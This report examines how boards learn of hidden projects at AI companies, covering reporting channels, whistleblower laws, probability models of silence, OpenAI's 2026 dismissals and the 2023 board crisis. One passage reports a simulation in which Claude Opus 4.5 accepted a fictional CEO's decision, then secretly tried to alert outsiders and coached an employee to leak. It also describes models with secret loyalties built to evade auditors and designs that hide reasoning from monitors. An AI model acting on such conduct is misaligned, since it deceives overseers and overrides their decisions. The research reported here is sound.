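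Executives' access to a project's code is weak evidence that they knew about the project, because they can open many more files than they read.

AI agents reduce the number of witnesses further. If three people can run a project that once needed 30, the number who might object or talk falls by nine-tenths. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could enforce a ban on some AI research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of that research eventually, and notes that they are easy to copy and considerably harder to detect than human researchers. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) suggests that organisations treat such systems as possible insiders, meaning trusted parties who could misuse their access, and assess how covertly each could act.

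Some research would also use too little computing power to reach anyone's approval limit. Scher cites an analysis which found that around half of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed using the equivalent of fewer than eight high-end chips. But an idea that works in a small experiment often fails at full size, so a team that wants to rely on it usually needs a larger run, which is easier to notice. Researchers also tend to write down what they tried. If agents ran the project, the fullest notes may be in their logs, and there may be only a handful of people to question about them.

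One of Scher's proposals would make silence riskier for the few people left. He suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way. An AI company could ask employees to sign a similar statement about unreviewed projects. A signature would not prove that the signer knew nothing, but if the signer did know, the statement would be a dated record of the lie.

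A "secret loyalty" could be among the hardest projects to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that serves a particular person or group without its operators, auditors or users being told. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the research organisation Forethought, adds to the definition that somebody must have caused this intentionally. The beneficiary might be a foreign state or an executive at the company. Few people need to know about it, because the loyalty is stored in the model's billions of numbers, which nobody can read as they would read code, and the model may behave normally except in rare situations. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already trained experimental versions that evade auditors who can only question the model. The people who altered the training may be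 the only witnesses, so an investigator would need the stored training data and the record of who changed it. Even proof that a model favoured the company's chief executive would not show that she knew, since an employee hoping to please her could have arranged it alone.

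## Internal reporting channels and what their silence shows

A board can learn of a project that only a dozen people know about if one of them reports it. After a scandal, executives may cite the lack of reports as evidence that they knew nothing. The strength of that evidence depends on what happens to concerns on their way from employees to directors.

### From an employee to the board

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds that another team trained a model on pathogen data and skipped the safety review. Her concern has to pass through six steps to reach the directors, and it can stop at any of them.

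| Step | What happens | Record it leaves | How the concern can stop there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She looks for the model's review and can't find one | Her searches, notes and file access | She assumes the review exists somewhere else |
| Deciding to report | She weighs the risk to her job and asks friends for advice | Private messages; a visit to the page with the reporting policy | She decides it is somebody else's business |
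| Intake | She tells her manager or uses a hotline | A case number, a time and her own words | The manager treats it as a chat and writes nothing down |
| Triage | A case handler decides how serious it is | A category, a severity rating and the handler's name | The handler files it as a quarrel between teams |
| Escalation | The handler sends it to an executive or a committee | Emails, meeting invitations and the case history | The handler asks the team's own head, who denies it |
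| Summary | Staff condense the quarter's cases for the board | Drafts and the final board paper | The paper gives only the number of cases |

The first two steps leave nothing in the company's reporting system, because the tester hasn't used it yet. An investigator who looks only there will miss an employee who worried for a month, asked two friends what to do and let the matter drop. Her messages would show that she had the concern and roughly when. They might also show why she dropped it, for example because one of the friends told her the chief executive already knew.

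The summary can leave out almost everything in a report. Directors might read in a quarterly paper that staff raised 14 concerns and that the company closed 12 of them. If the tester's report is one of the 12, the paper counted her concern, but the directors learned nothing from it about the model.

A logged report that reached a leader is among the best evidence of knowledge. If the general counsel forwarded a tester's allegation of a skipped review, in the tester's own words, to the chief executive on 3 June, and the chief executive replied asking for an update, she knew of the allegation from that day, even if she didn't believe it. A log entry such as "escalated to executive team" is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show which executive received the report or how much of it.

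An empty reporting log is weak evidence that a leader didn't know of a project, because leaders learn of projects in many other ways. A chief executive who approved a project already knows about it, and an employee who knows that she approved it is unlikely to report it to her. Suppose that one in five chief executives who know of a hidden project has received a report about it through the company's channel. The log would then contain no report to her in 80% of the cases where she knew and in all the cases where she didn't, a likelihood ratio of 0.8. If the base rate of knowing is 20%, an empty log lowers the probability that she knew only to about 17%.

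### The channels AI companies have

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that it was creating an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible breach of the framework through the company's policy on raising concerns, and OpenAI commits to tracking and investigating these reports. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though access to very sensitive information is limited. If an employee asked for the summary of a review that never took place, the request and any reply would be useful records.

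At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024 let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who carries out the policy. Reports about that officer's own conduct were to go to one or more directors instead. The officer also had to update the board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends, which would have left the officer to judge which cases were substantial. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so an investigator needs the version in force on the day of the report.

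Staff can also go around these channels. They can write to directors, as some OpenAI researchers reportedly did in 2023 about a project called Q*, or email executives, as the two employees worried about monitoring did, according to Frenkel and colleagues. NDTV reported that some of the staff who took security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. Little of this would appear in a hotline's log, so an investigator should search the directors' and executives' own messages before concluding that staff raised no concerns.

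### What the law requires

California has the most detailed rules. SB 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous reports. A large developer is one whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

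The company must update the person who made the report every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done. It must also share "the disclosures and responses" with officers and directors at least once a quarter. That wording refers to the reports themselves, so a count of cases would hardly satisfy it. An executive who claims never to have heard of an old report made through this process is implying that the company broke the law, that she did not read what it gave her, or that an exception applied.

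The details of the wording limit how far an investigator can take this argument:

- The process is for "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains servers and stumbles on the model is probably not one, though California's general whistleblower law still protects her.
- The report must concern a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk" or a breach of the state's rules for AI developers. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A skipped review could count as a breach of the rules if the company's own published framework requires the review, because SB 53 penalises developers that do not follow their frameworks.
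- An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous process, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to get the law's protection against retaliation.
- "At least once each quarter" allows long gaps. A company that shares reports on 1 January and again on 30 June has done so once in each quarter, yet a report made on 2 January would have waited almost six months.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share it does not apply "with respect to that officer or director", though the others must still receive it. The exception does not forbid the company to show the accused person the report, so it does not prove that she never saw it. If the person who decides whom a report accuses is a lawyer who answers to the chief executive, that decision deserves a close look. The exception can also work against an innocent leader. If the tester wrongly writes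 that the chief executive ordered the pathogen run, the company may keep the report from a chief executive who would have stopped the run.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally barred companies from retaliating against employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. The amended version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 drops this section, according to Cooley, so earlier descriptions of the Act are out of date on this point. New York's general labour law still protects many whistleblowers.

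The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets any "member of the public" report a critical safety incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Employees could presumably use this route after the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office must review companies' reports but is not required to review the public's. The definition of an incident mostly requires that somebody has already been hurt, or that a model has deceived its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Secretly training a model that has never been used would not meet this definition.

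In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires organisations with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days, give the reporter feedback within three months of the acknowledgement, and keep a record of every report. If an employee shows in court that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, the court must presume retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office has also had its own online tool for reporting such breaches since November 2025.

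The directive does not require anyone to tell the directors about a warning, so a European log can show exactly when a company received one without showing whether the board knew. In California, the quarterly updates to leaders should leave a separate record of what the company gave them and when.

### Internal audit

A reporting channel works only if an employee is willing to use it, but an internal audit department can look for problems without waiting for a report. It checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, without going through senior management. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) places it third in what risk managers call the "three lines". The first line is the teams that build and sell the product, and the second is the specialists in risk, security and legal compliance who support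 and challenge those teams. Internal audit takes no part in running the business.

At an AI company, an auditor could compare the chip-allocation system's list of training runs above a certain size with the list of completed safety reviews. Any run missing from the second list would need an explanation. This comparison would reveal the tester's pathogen model if its training run was above that size, even if every employee who knew about it stayed silent. Schuett adds that auditors can receive whistleblowers' reports, which gives staff a reporting route that executives don't control.

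An audit produces a plan, working papers, a report to the committee and a written reply from management. If the report mentions the missing review, the directors on the committee learned of it when they read the report or heard the auditor present it. If an executive removed the biology team from the audit plan, the earlier draft is important evidence about that executive.

Schuett also lists weaknesses of internal audit: senior management can capture the department, auditors slow the work down, and the department's usefulness depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices. Auditors who have spent their careers checking accounts may struggle to judge a test for dangerous biological capabilities. An investigator can test for capture by asking who sets the head of audit's pay, who can dismiss her and whether she ever meets the committee without executives present. The New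 York Stock Exchange requires the companies it lists to have an internal audit function, so some AI companies may set one up before they sell shares to the public.

New York's original act would also have made developers pay for an independent outside audit every year. According to Cooley, the amendment dropped that requirement, and California has no equivalent.

### Why staff stay silent, and whether hotlines work

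Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). About 85% had at some time felt unable to raise an important issue with a superior. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or as troublemakers, and so damaging relationships they valued. Forty people from a few industries cannot give a reliable rate for AI companies, but the reason is still relevant, because a law against dismissing whistleblowers does little for someone who mainly fears her colleagues' disapproval.

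For *Paper versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes contacted the hotlines of nearly 250 companies with enquiries about possible misconduct. At about a fifth of them, he met an obstacle that would have hindered a report, such as a contact route that didn't work. An empty log can therefore mean either that nobody had anything to report or that employees tried to report something and gave up. An investigator can easily repeat Soltes's method by submitting a test report and seeing where it arrives.

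Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through a commercial hotline provider, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and about 20% less paid in settlements over the next three years. This is a correlation, and companies that encourage reports may be better run in other ways. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a company with few internal reports has little misconduct.

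The evidence most directly aimed at AI policy comes from Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). They drew 30 cases at random from published lists of notable whistleblowers and recorded 58 facts about each. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First report went to somebody inside the organisation | 50% |
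| Final report went to somebody outside it | At least 83% |
| First report came within a year of discovering the wrongdoing | At least 67% |
| Fear of retaliation weighed against reporting | 43–83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act weighed against reporting | 40–83% |
| Whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Organisation unfairly dismissed the whistleblower | 20–30% |
| Whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |

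The ranges are wide where public sources don't settle every case. Half of these people went outside first, so their organisations' internal logs could have been empty while they were already talking to a regulator or a newspaper. That share is probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because cases that managers resolve internally rarely become well known. The sample also contains nobody who noticed wrongdoing and kept quiet, and only four people who sought anonymity, two of whom were later exposed by others.

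### The arithmetic of silence

Suppose 12 people know of a hidden project and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that all 12 keep quiet is 0.95^12, or about 54%, so the chance of at least one report is about 46%. Suppose also that the company's channel has a 60% chance of passing the concern on to the board, for example because the channel works 80% of the time and the case handler recognises a serious concern 75% of the time. The board then has about a 28% chance (0.46 × 0.6) of hearing of the project and about a 72% chance of hearing nothing.

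If 200 people know, at least one of them is almost certain to report it, but there is still about a 40% chance that the board hears nothing. Beyond a certain number, additional witnesses hardly help, because the channel has only a 60% chance of passing a report to the board.

This result assumes that a single decision determines whether all the reports about the project reach the board. That is realistic if one handler groups the reports into one case, or if they all pass through an executive who wants the project to continue. If a different person judged each report independently, each witness would have a 3% chance of alerting the board (0.05 × 0.6), and the chance that none of 200 witnesses did so would be only about 0.2%. So a second, independent route to the directors, such as internal audit or direct access to the chair of the safety committee, can do more to inform them than a hundred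 extra witnesses using the first route.

A director can use the same figures to decide how much silence should reassure her. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the company has a hidden project known to 12 people, and a year passes without a report. Silence is certain if there is no such project and 72% likely if there is one, so her estimate should fall only to about 15%. If 200 people would have known about the project, her estimate should fall to about 9%.

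Like Grimes's formula for leaks, this model assumes that people decide independently, but the dismissal of one colleague can silence many others at once.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and alignment. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, which they deny.

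The background was a dispute about whether people will still be able to see how AI models reason. OpenAI's recent models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought", which researchers read to catch misconduct. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a draft asking companies not to adopt them. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, carried by the Hindustan Times, Balesni posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, to whom he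 sent a version without company secrets.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation and argued inside the company that METR would not get enough access. According to OpenAI, its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. METR had brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's own chat system and on Signal, a private messaging app.

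On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers, among others, to come to meetings, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. About a week later the company dismissed the three in separate meetings, all at 2 p.m.

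| Researcher | The reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outside party through "unsanctioned channels", and the way he communicated with METR | He tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing as the investigation went on |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, so OpenAI no longer trusted him | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
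| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

Balesni and Korbak say the company also cited the disappearing messages on their phones. According to KJZZ, Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing.

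On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders wrote publicly that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described, but gave no details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. They also denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had violated policies more than once. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that nobody had approved the use of Signal, that this was not the only reason for the firings, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

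In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of the leak. They wrote that they had no motive, since the article hurt their own work on limits for opaque designs. They also mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models' reasoning readable, and write down how staff may work with outside safety groups.

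The main disagreement is whether the rules were clear when the three acted. A written policy on Signal and outside contacts that predated their conversations would support OpenAI, while evidence that colleagues did the same things and kept their jobs would support the researchers. Neither is public. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

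SB 53 may offer the researchers only partial help. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and certain colleagues with power to investigate, but does not list outside safety groups. Balesni's talks with an executive might qualify if they concerned a specific and substantial danger. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

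### What the dismissals do to later silence

OpenAI's other employees cannot read the investigation file, so the effect on them depends on what they believe happened. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, but he has a stake in the matter, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers, treats the dismissals as a warning to others, but its writers also have a stake. On the other hand, 394 OpenAI employees, roughly 9% of the staff, signed a petition to slow down AI development. They signed before the dismissals, though, and signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than reporting one's own manager.

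If the dismissals made each witness less willing to report, say with a 2% chance instead of 5%, the board would hear nothing this often:

| People who know | Each reports with probability 5% | Each reports with probability 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 96% |
| 12 | 72% | 87% |
| 50 | 45% | 62% |
| 200 | 40% | 41% |

Fear matters most for medium-sized projects. The board would probably not have heard of the smallest ones even without it, and the largest have so many witnesses that somebody still reports them. A year of silence would now lower the director's suspicion of a project known to 12 people from 20% to only about 18%.

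An investigator can look for such a change by comparing the number of reports the channel received per month before and after October 2026. A fall could mean that staff are afraid to report or that there are fewer problems, and a rise could just reflect the publicity. A shift from named to anonymous reports would be easier to interpret. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must also publish yearly figures on the reports that covered employees make to the state. If reports to the state rise while a company's internal reports fall, its staff have probably stopped trusting the internal channel.

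Through the letter, the Safety and Security Committee's members have also heard from three people who worked at the organisation that staff are afraid to speak. They may think the claim exaggerated, but if a hidden project is later discovered, they will find it harder to argue that the absence of reports had reassured them.

### AI systems as reporters

An AI system with access to company files could notice a hidden project and report it when no employee dares to. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic researchers tested this. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 the role of an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team, told it to "do the right thing", and let it find conflicting results in a safety test of a new model. It told colleagues and then emailed a fictional version of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who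 replied that he had reviewed the evidence and decided to proceed. The assistant accepted this in writing, then tried to alert outside researchers. When that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and coached her on leaking it. Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher, regards this as an AI out of control even if its motives were ethical. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, cautioned that researchers can set up such scenarios to produce a particular outcome, so the result is poor evidence of how often a real system would do this. In a real company, the email and the reply would show that the chief executive had heard the concern. The AI system's report would still need checking, as an employee's would, since such systems can misread a test or invent a result.

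## When the chief executive knows and the board does not

A chief executive who learns of a concern may not pass it on to the board. Of an organisation's leaders, the board is the easiest to keep uninformed, because nobody has to lie to it. Staff who hide a large training run from the chief executive need a cover story for the chips it uses, but a chief executive who hides the same run from the board may only need to leave it off the agenda.

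Most directors have other jobs, and few boards employ staff of their own. Suppose a board meets six times a year for four hours, at a company whose 700 employees each work 2,000 hours. It has 24 hours a year to oversee 1.4 million hours of work, and the chief executive usually has the most say over how the board uses that time. If the chief executive leaves something out, employees seldom correct the omission, because they don't see the board's papers and tend to assume that directors have heard about anything important.

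Ilya Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023. In sworn testimony two years later, reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that Tasha McCauley, an outside director, came to the company's offices about as often as the board met. He didn't think Helen Toner, another outside director, attended every meeting in person. He had seldom dealt with either of them that year, and he thought the board was inexperienced.

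*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists six directors at the time the board dismissed Sam Altman. Three of them, Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. So when former directors say that "the board" did not know something, they can mean only the directors from outside the company.

### The dismissal and the trial

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

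Much of the evidence about what the old board knew comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in California in spring 2026. An advisory jury deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers reserved the right to appeal, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

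Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before jurors could weigh its merits. The claim would have been late whether or not Altman misled his directors, so the verdict is not evidence either way. The testimony is still useful because witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could question them.

Nearly all of these witnesses had some interest in the outcome. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman and then lost their seats. Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 to 2023, works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, have since founded rival AI companies. Murati's criticism is more credible because she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology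 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

Four claims about the board matter most here.

| Claim | Who made it | Reply | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter | Toner; Zilis and McCauley also say the board had no notice | Altman disputes Toner's recollection; later directors say it was a research project on an existing model | Strong that outside directors did not know; weak that anyone meant to hide it |
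| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety panel reviewed it | Toner and a former employee | Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it | Very strong on the skipped review; weak on when Altman knew |
| Altman misdescribed safety reviews to directors | Toner; Murati says he misled her too | Altman denies misleading people in business | Moderate; depends on documents that are mostly not public |
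| Altman did not disclose that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund | Toner | OpenAI says the arrangement was temporary | Conclusive on ownership; moderate on non-disclosure |

### ChatGPT

Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that nobody told the board about ChatGPT's launch in advance and that board members "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’*. She repeated this under oath in 2026, according to Daily Journal. Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about a launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to The Verge's live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

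Each former director can say first-hand only that nobody told her, but three such accounts make it very likely that management did not formally notify the outside directors. Zilis's account is also easy to check, because if the whole board complained, its emails from December 2022 should contain the complaint.

Taylor and Summers replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. Neither was a director in 2022, so they could not contradict her from memory. Their argument is consistent with directors having heard nothing, and it explains why management might not have thought to tell them.

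That explanation is plausible. ChatGPT was a public website, so not telling the directors could at most have kept them from objecting before the launch. The omission looks much worse now than it would have that November, because ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within two months. Toner also testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. That suggests a habit of leaving the board out rather than a decision to conceal this product.

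A chief executive who expects objections can gain a good deal by keeping a release secret for a week, because directors can hardly withdraw a product once it is popular. To judge whether management hid ChatGPT or thought it too minor to mention, an investigator could check whether management had told the board about smaller releases. If it had, leaving out ChatGPT would need a reason. If the board's papers never covered releases, management probably thought this one too minor. The second explanation seems more likely on the public evidence, though a draft agenda from which somebody had removed ChatGPT would change that.

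ChatGPT may not count as a hidden project, because it isn't clear that any rule entitled directors to hear about launches. If there was no such rule, that would support Toner's broader complaint that Altman decided what the board needed to know.

### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft created a joint panel, the Deployment Safety Board, to review risky models before release. Microsoft ran a version of GPT-4 through its Bing search engine in India before the panel evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for more advanced AI, testified that the model was not a huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents.

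When The New York Times asked about the test in June 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that the panel had not reviewed it beforehand. Companies rarely admit such a thing falsely, so this is almost certainly true.

It's less clear what Altman knew. Toner testified that the directors had not known of the release beforehand, according to Local News Matters (2026). Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that an employee told one director in a hallway about the missing approval after a six-hour board meeting, and that neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it during the meeting.

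However, Microsoft ran the test, and Altman may have heard of it late. His silence at the meeting is evidence of concealment only if he knew by then that the review had not happened. Comparing the date of the meeting with the date of the earliest message about the test in his inbox would come close to settling whether he knew, which testimony about his character cannot do.

### What directors heard about safety reviews

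Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". An accusation this general is hard to test, but Hagey's article gives a specific example. She reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that the joint panel had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4, and that Toner asked for the documents and found the panel had approved only one. Such documents could prove that the statement was false, but not that Altman knew it was, since he might have been repeating what a subordinate told him.

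A second example is GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Toner testified that the joint panel did not review the model and that Altman told the board it did not need a review. By that account, Altman did not hide the missing review from the directors, who could have asked why it was missing, so the complaint has to be that his claim that the model needed none was false.

Murati testified that Altman falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model could skip the joint panel, the DSB, according to AI Directory, a website that summarised her recorded testimony. Sutskever had made the same accusation in a 2023 memo to directors, in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer.

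Sutskever adds no independent evidence to Murati's account on this point, because the screenshots in that section of his memo came from her and he had not spoken to Kwon. He admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Kwon is the best witness to his own opinion, and anything he wrote to Altman at the time would be better evidence still.

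Altman's denial under oath was as general as Toner's accusation. According to DW, when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he had misled people in business, he replied, "I do not think so". That answer does not establish what he told the board about any particular review.

### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. Altman legally owned it for some years, and Toner says he never told the board. OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that it had put the fund in his name because that was the quickest way to start, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It has since transferred the fund to someone else.

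Nobody disputes that Altman owned the fund, but there is little public evidence about whether he disclosed it to the board. McCauley's testimony that directors worried about undisclosed conflicts of interest gives Toner some support. But Zilis, who was generally critical of Altman, testified that he and Brockman disclosed their stakes in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, when the board considered buying energy from it, and that they did not vote. Altman may still have overlooked disclosing the fund. The board's conflict-of-interest forms, if it used any, would show what he declared.

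The fund has little to do with safety and is relevant only because a chief executive who was careless about telling directors one thing is somewhat more likely to have been careless about telling them another.

### The letter about Q*

Days after the dismissal, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. In the version TRT World carried, two unnamed people described the letter and a project called Q*, which could solve maths problems at grade-school level. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers said to have written it did not respond to questions. The Verge then quoted another unnamed person as saying that the board never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal.

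Early reports made the evidence look stronger than it was. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) said that Murati, an OpenAI executive, had acknowledged in a memo to staff both the project and a letter. OpenAI disputed this in a reply that Reuters later added to its report, saying she had only told employees what the media were about to report, without commenting on whether it was accurate.

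The project was probably real, since Altman soon afterwards called the story an "unfortunate leak". The letter is much more doubtful. The two anonymous accounts may be compatible, because researchers could have sent a letter to one director, or addressed it to the board and given it to an executive. Searching the six directors' inboxes would probably resolve this.

Even a genuine letter would be poor evidence that Altman had hidden Q* from the board. Sutskever was a director who also ran research, so he must have known of important work in his department. The day before the board dismissed him, Altman told an audience in San Francisco that he had recently been in the room when OpenAI pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". If that referred to Q*, as some reports assumed, he was hinting at the project in public.

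The letter also seems to have had little influence on the dismissal. Toner testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behaviour, including problems with honesty and candour, and that Sutskever had started the process by bringing his concerns to her.

### The WilmerHale review and the new board

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They concluded that trust between the old board and Altman had broken down, and that the board had been entitled to remove him, but that his conduct had not required it.

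Taylor, who now chairs the board, answered Toner's podcast by citing the review's finding that the dismissal had not been based on "concerns regarding product safety or security". That finding is about why the directors acted, and it could be correct even if all four claims are true, because directors can dismiss a chief executive for not telling them things without thinking any product dangerous. Toner's own account also stressed candour.

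WilmerHale saw documents that outsiders have not, so its conclusions carry weight. But it produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether the lawyers compared Altman's statements about safety reviews with the panel's records. Zilis testified that it deeply concerned her that the firm had not shared what really happened with the public. The directors who commissioned the review had also just agreed to Altman's return, though one of them, D'Angelo, had earlier voted to remove him.

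Taylor and Summers also wrote in 2024 that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact with the company. This is first-hand evidence, but Altman had just lost his job for a lack of candour and had strong reason to keep the new board informed, so it is weak evidence of how candid he was in 2022.

### The memos that The New Yorker described

In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who once led safety work at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted.

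Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes can't show what anyone told the board two years later. He also now competes with OpenAI, although he wrote the notes before that.

Sutskever's main memo, which was 52 pages long, begins by alleging that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked him for supporting screenshots, and that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo is strong evidence of what Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had read before they voted, but its claims about what Altman did are only as reliable as the source for each one.

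For example, the memo claimed that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was describing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Altman maintains that Y Combinator never fired him.

Sutskever did not send the memo to Altman or Brockman, although both were directors, and he used a form of disappearing email. He said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner had a similar fear. The outside directors therefore hid their inquiry from the chief executive, and the secrecy may have weakened it. Anyone who asked Kwon or Lightcap to confirm a claim risked alerting Altman. Sutskever later called the process rushed.

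### The duty of oversight

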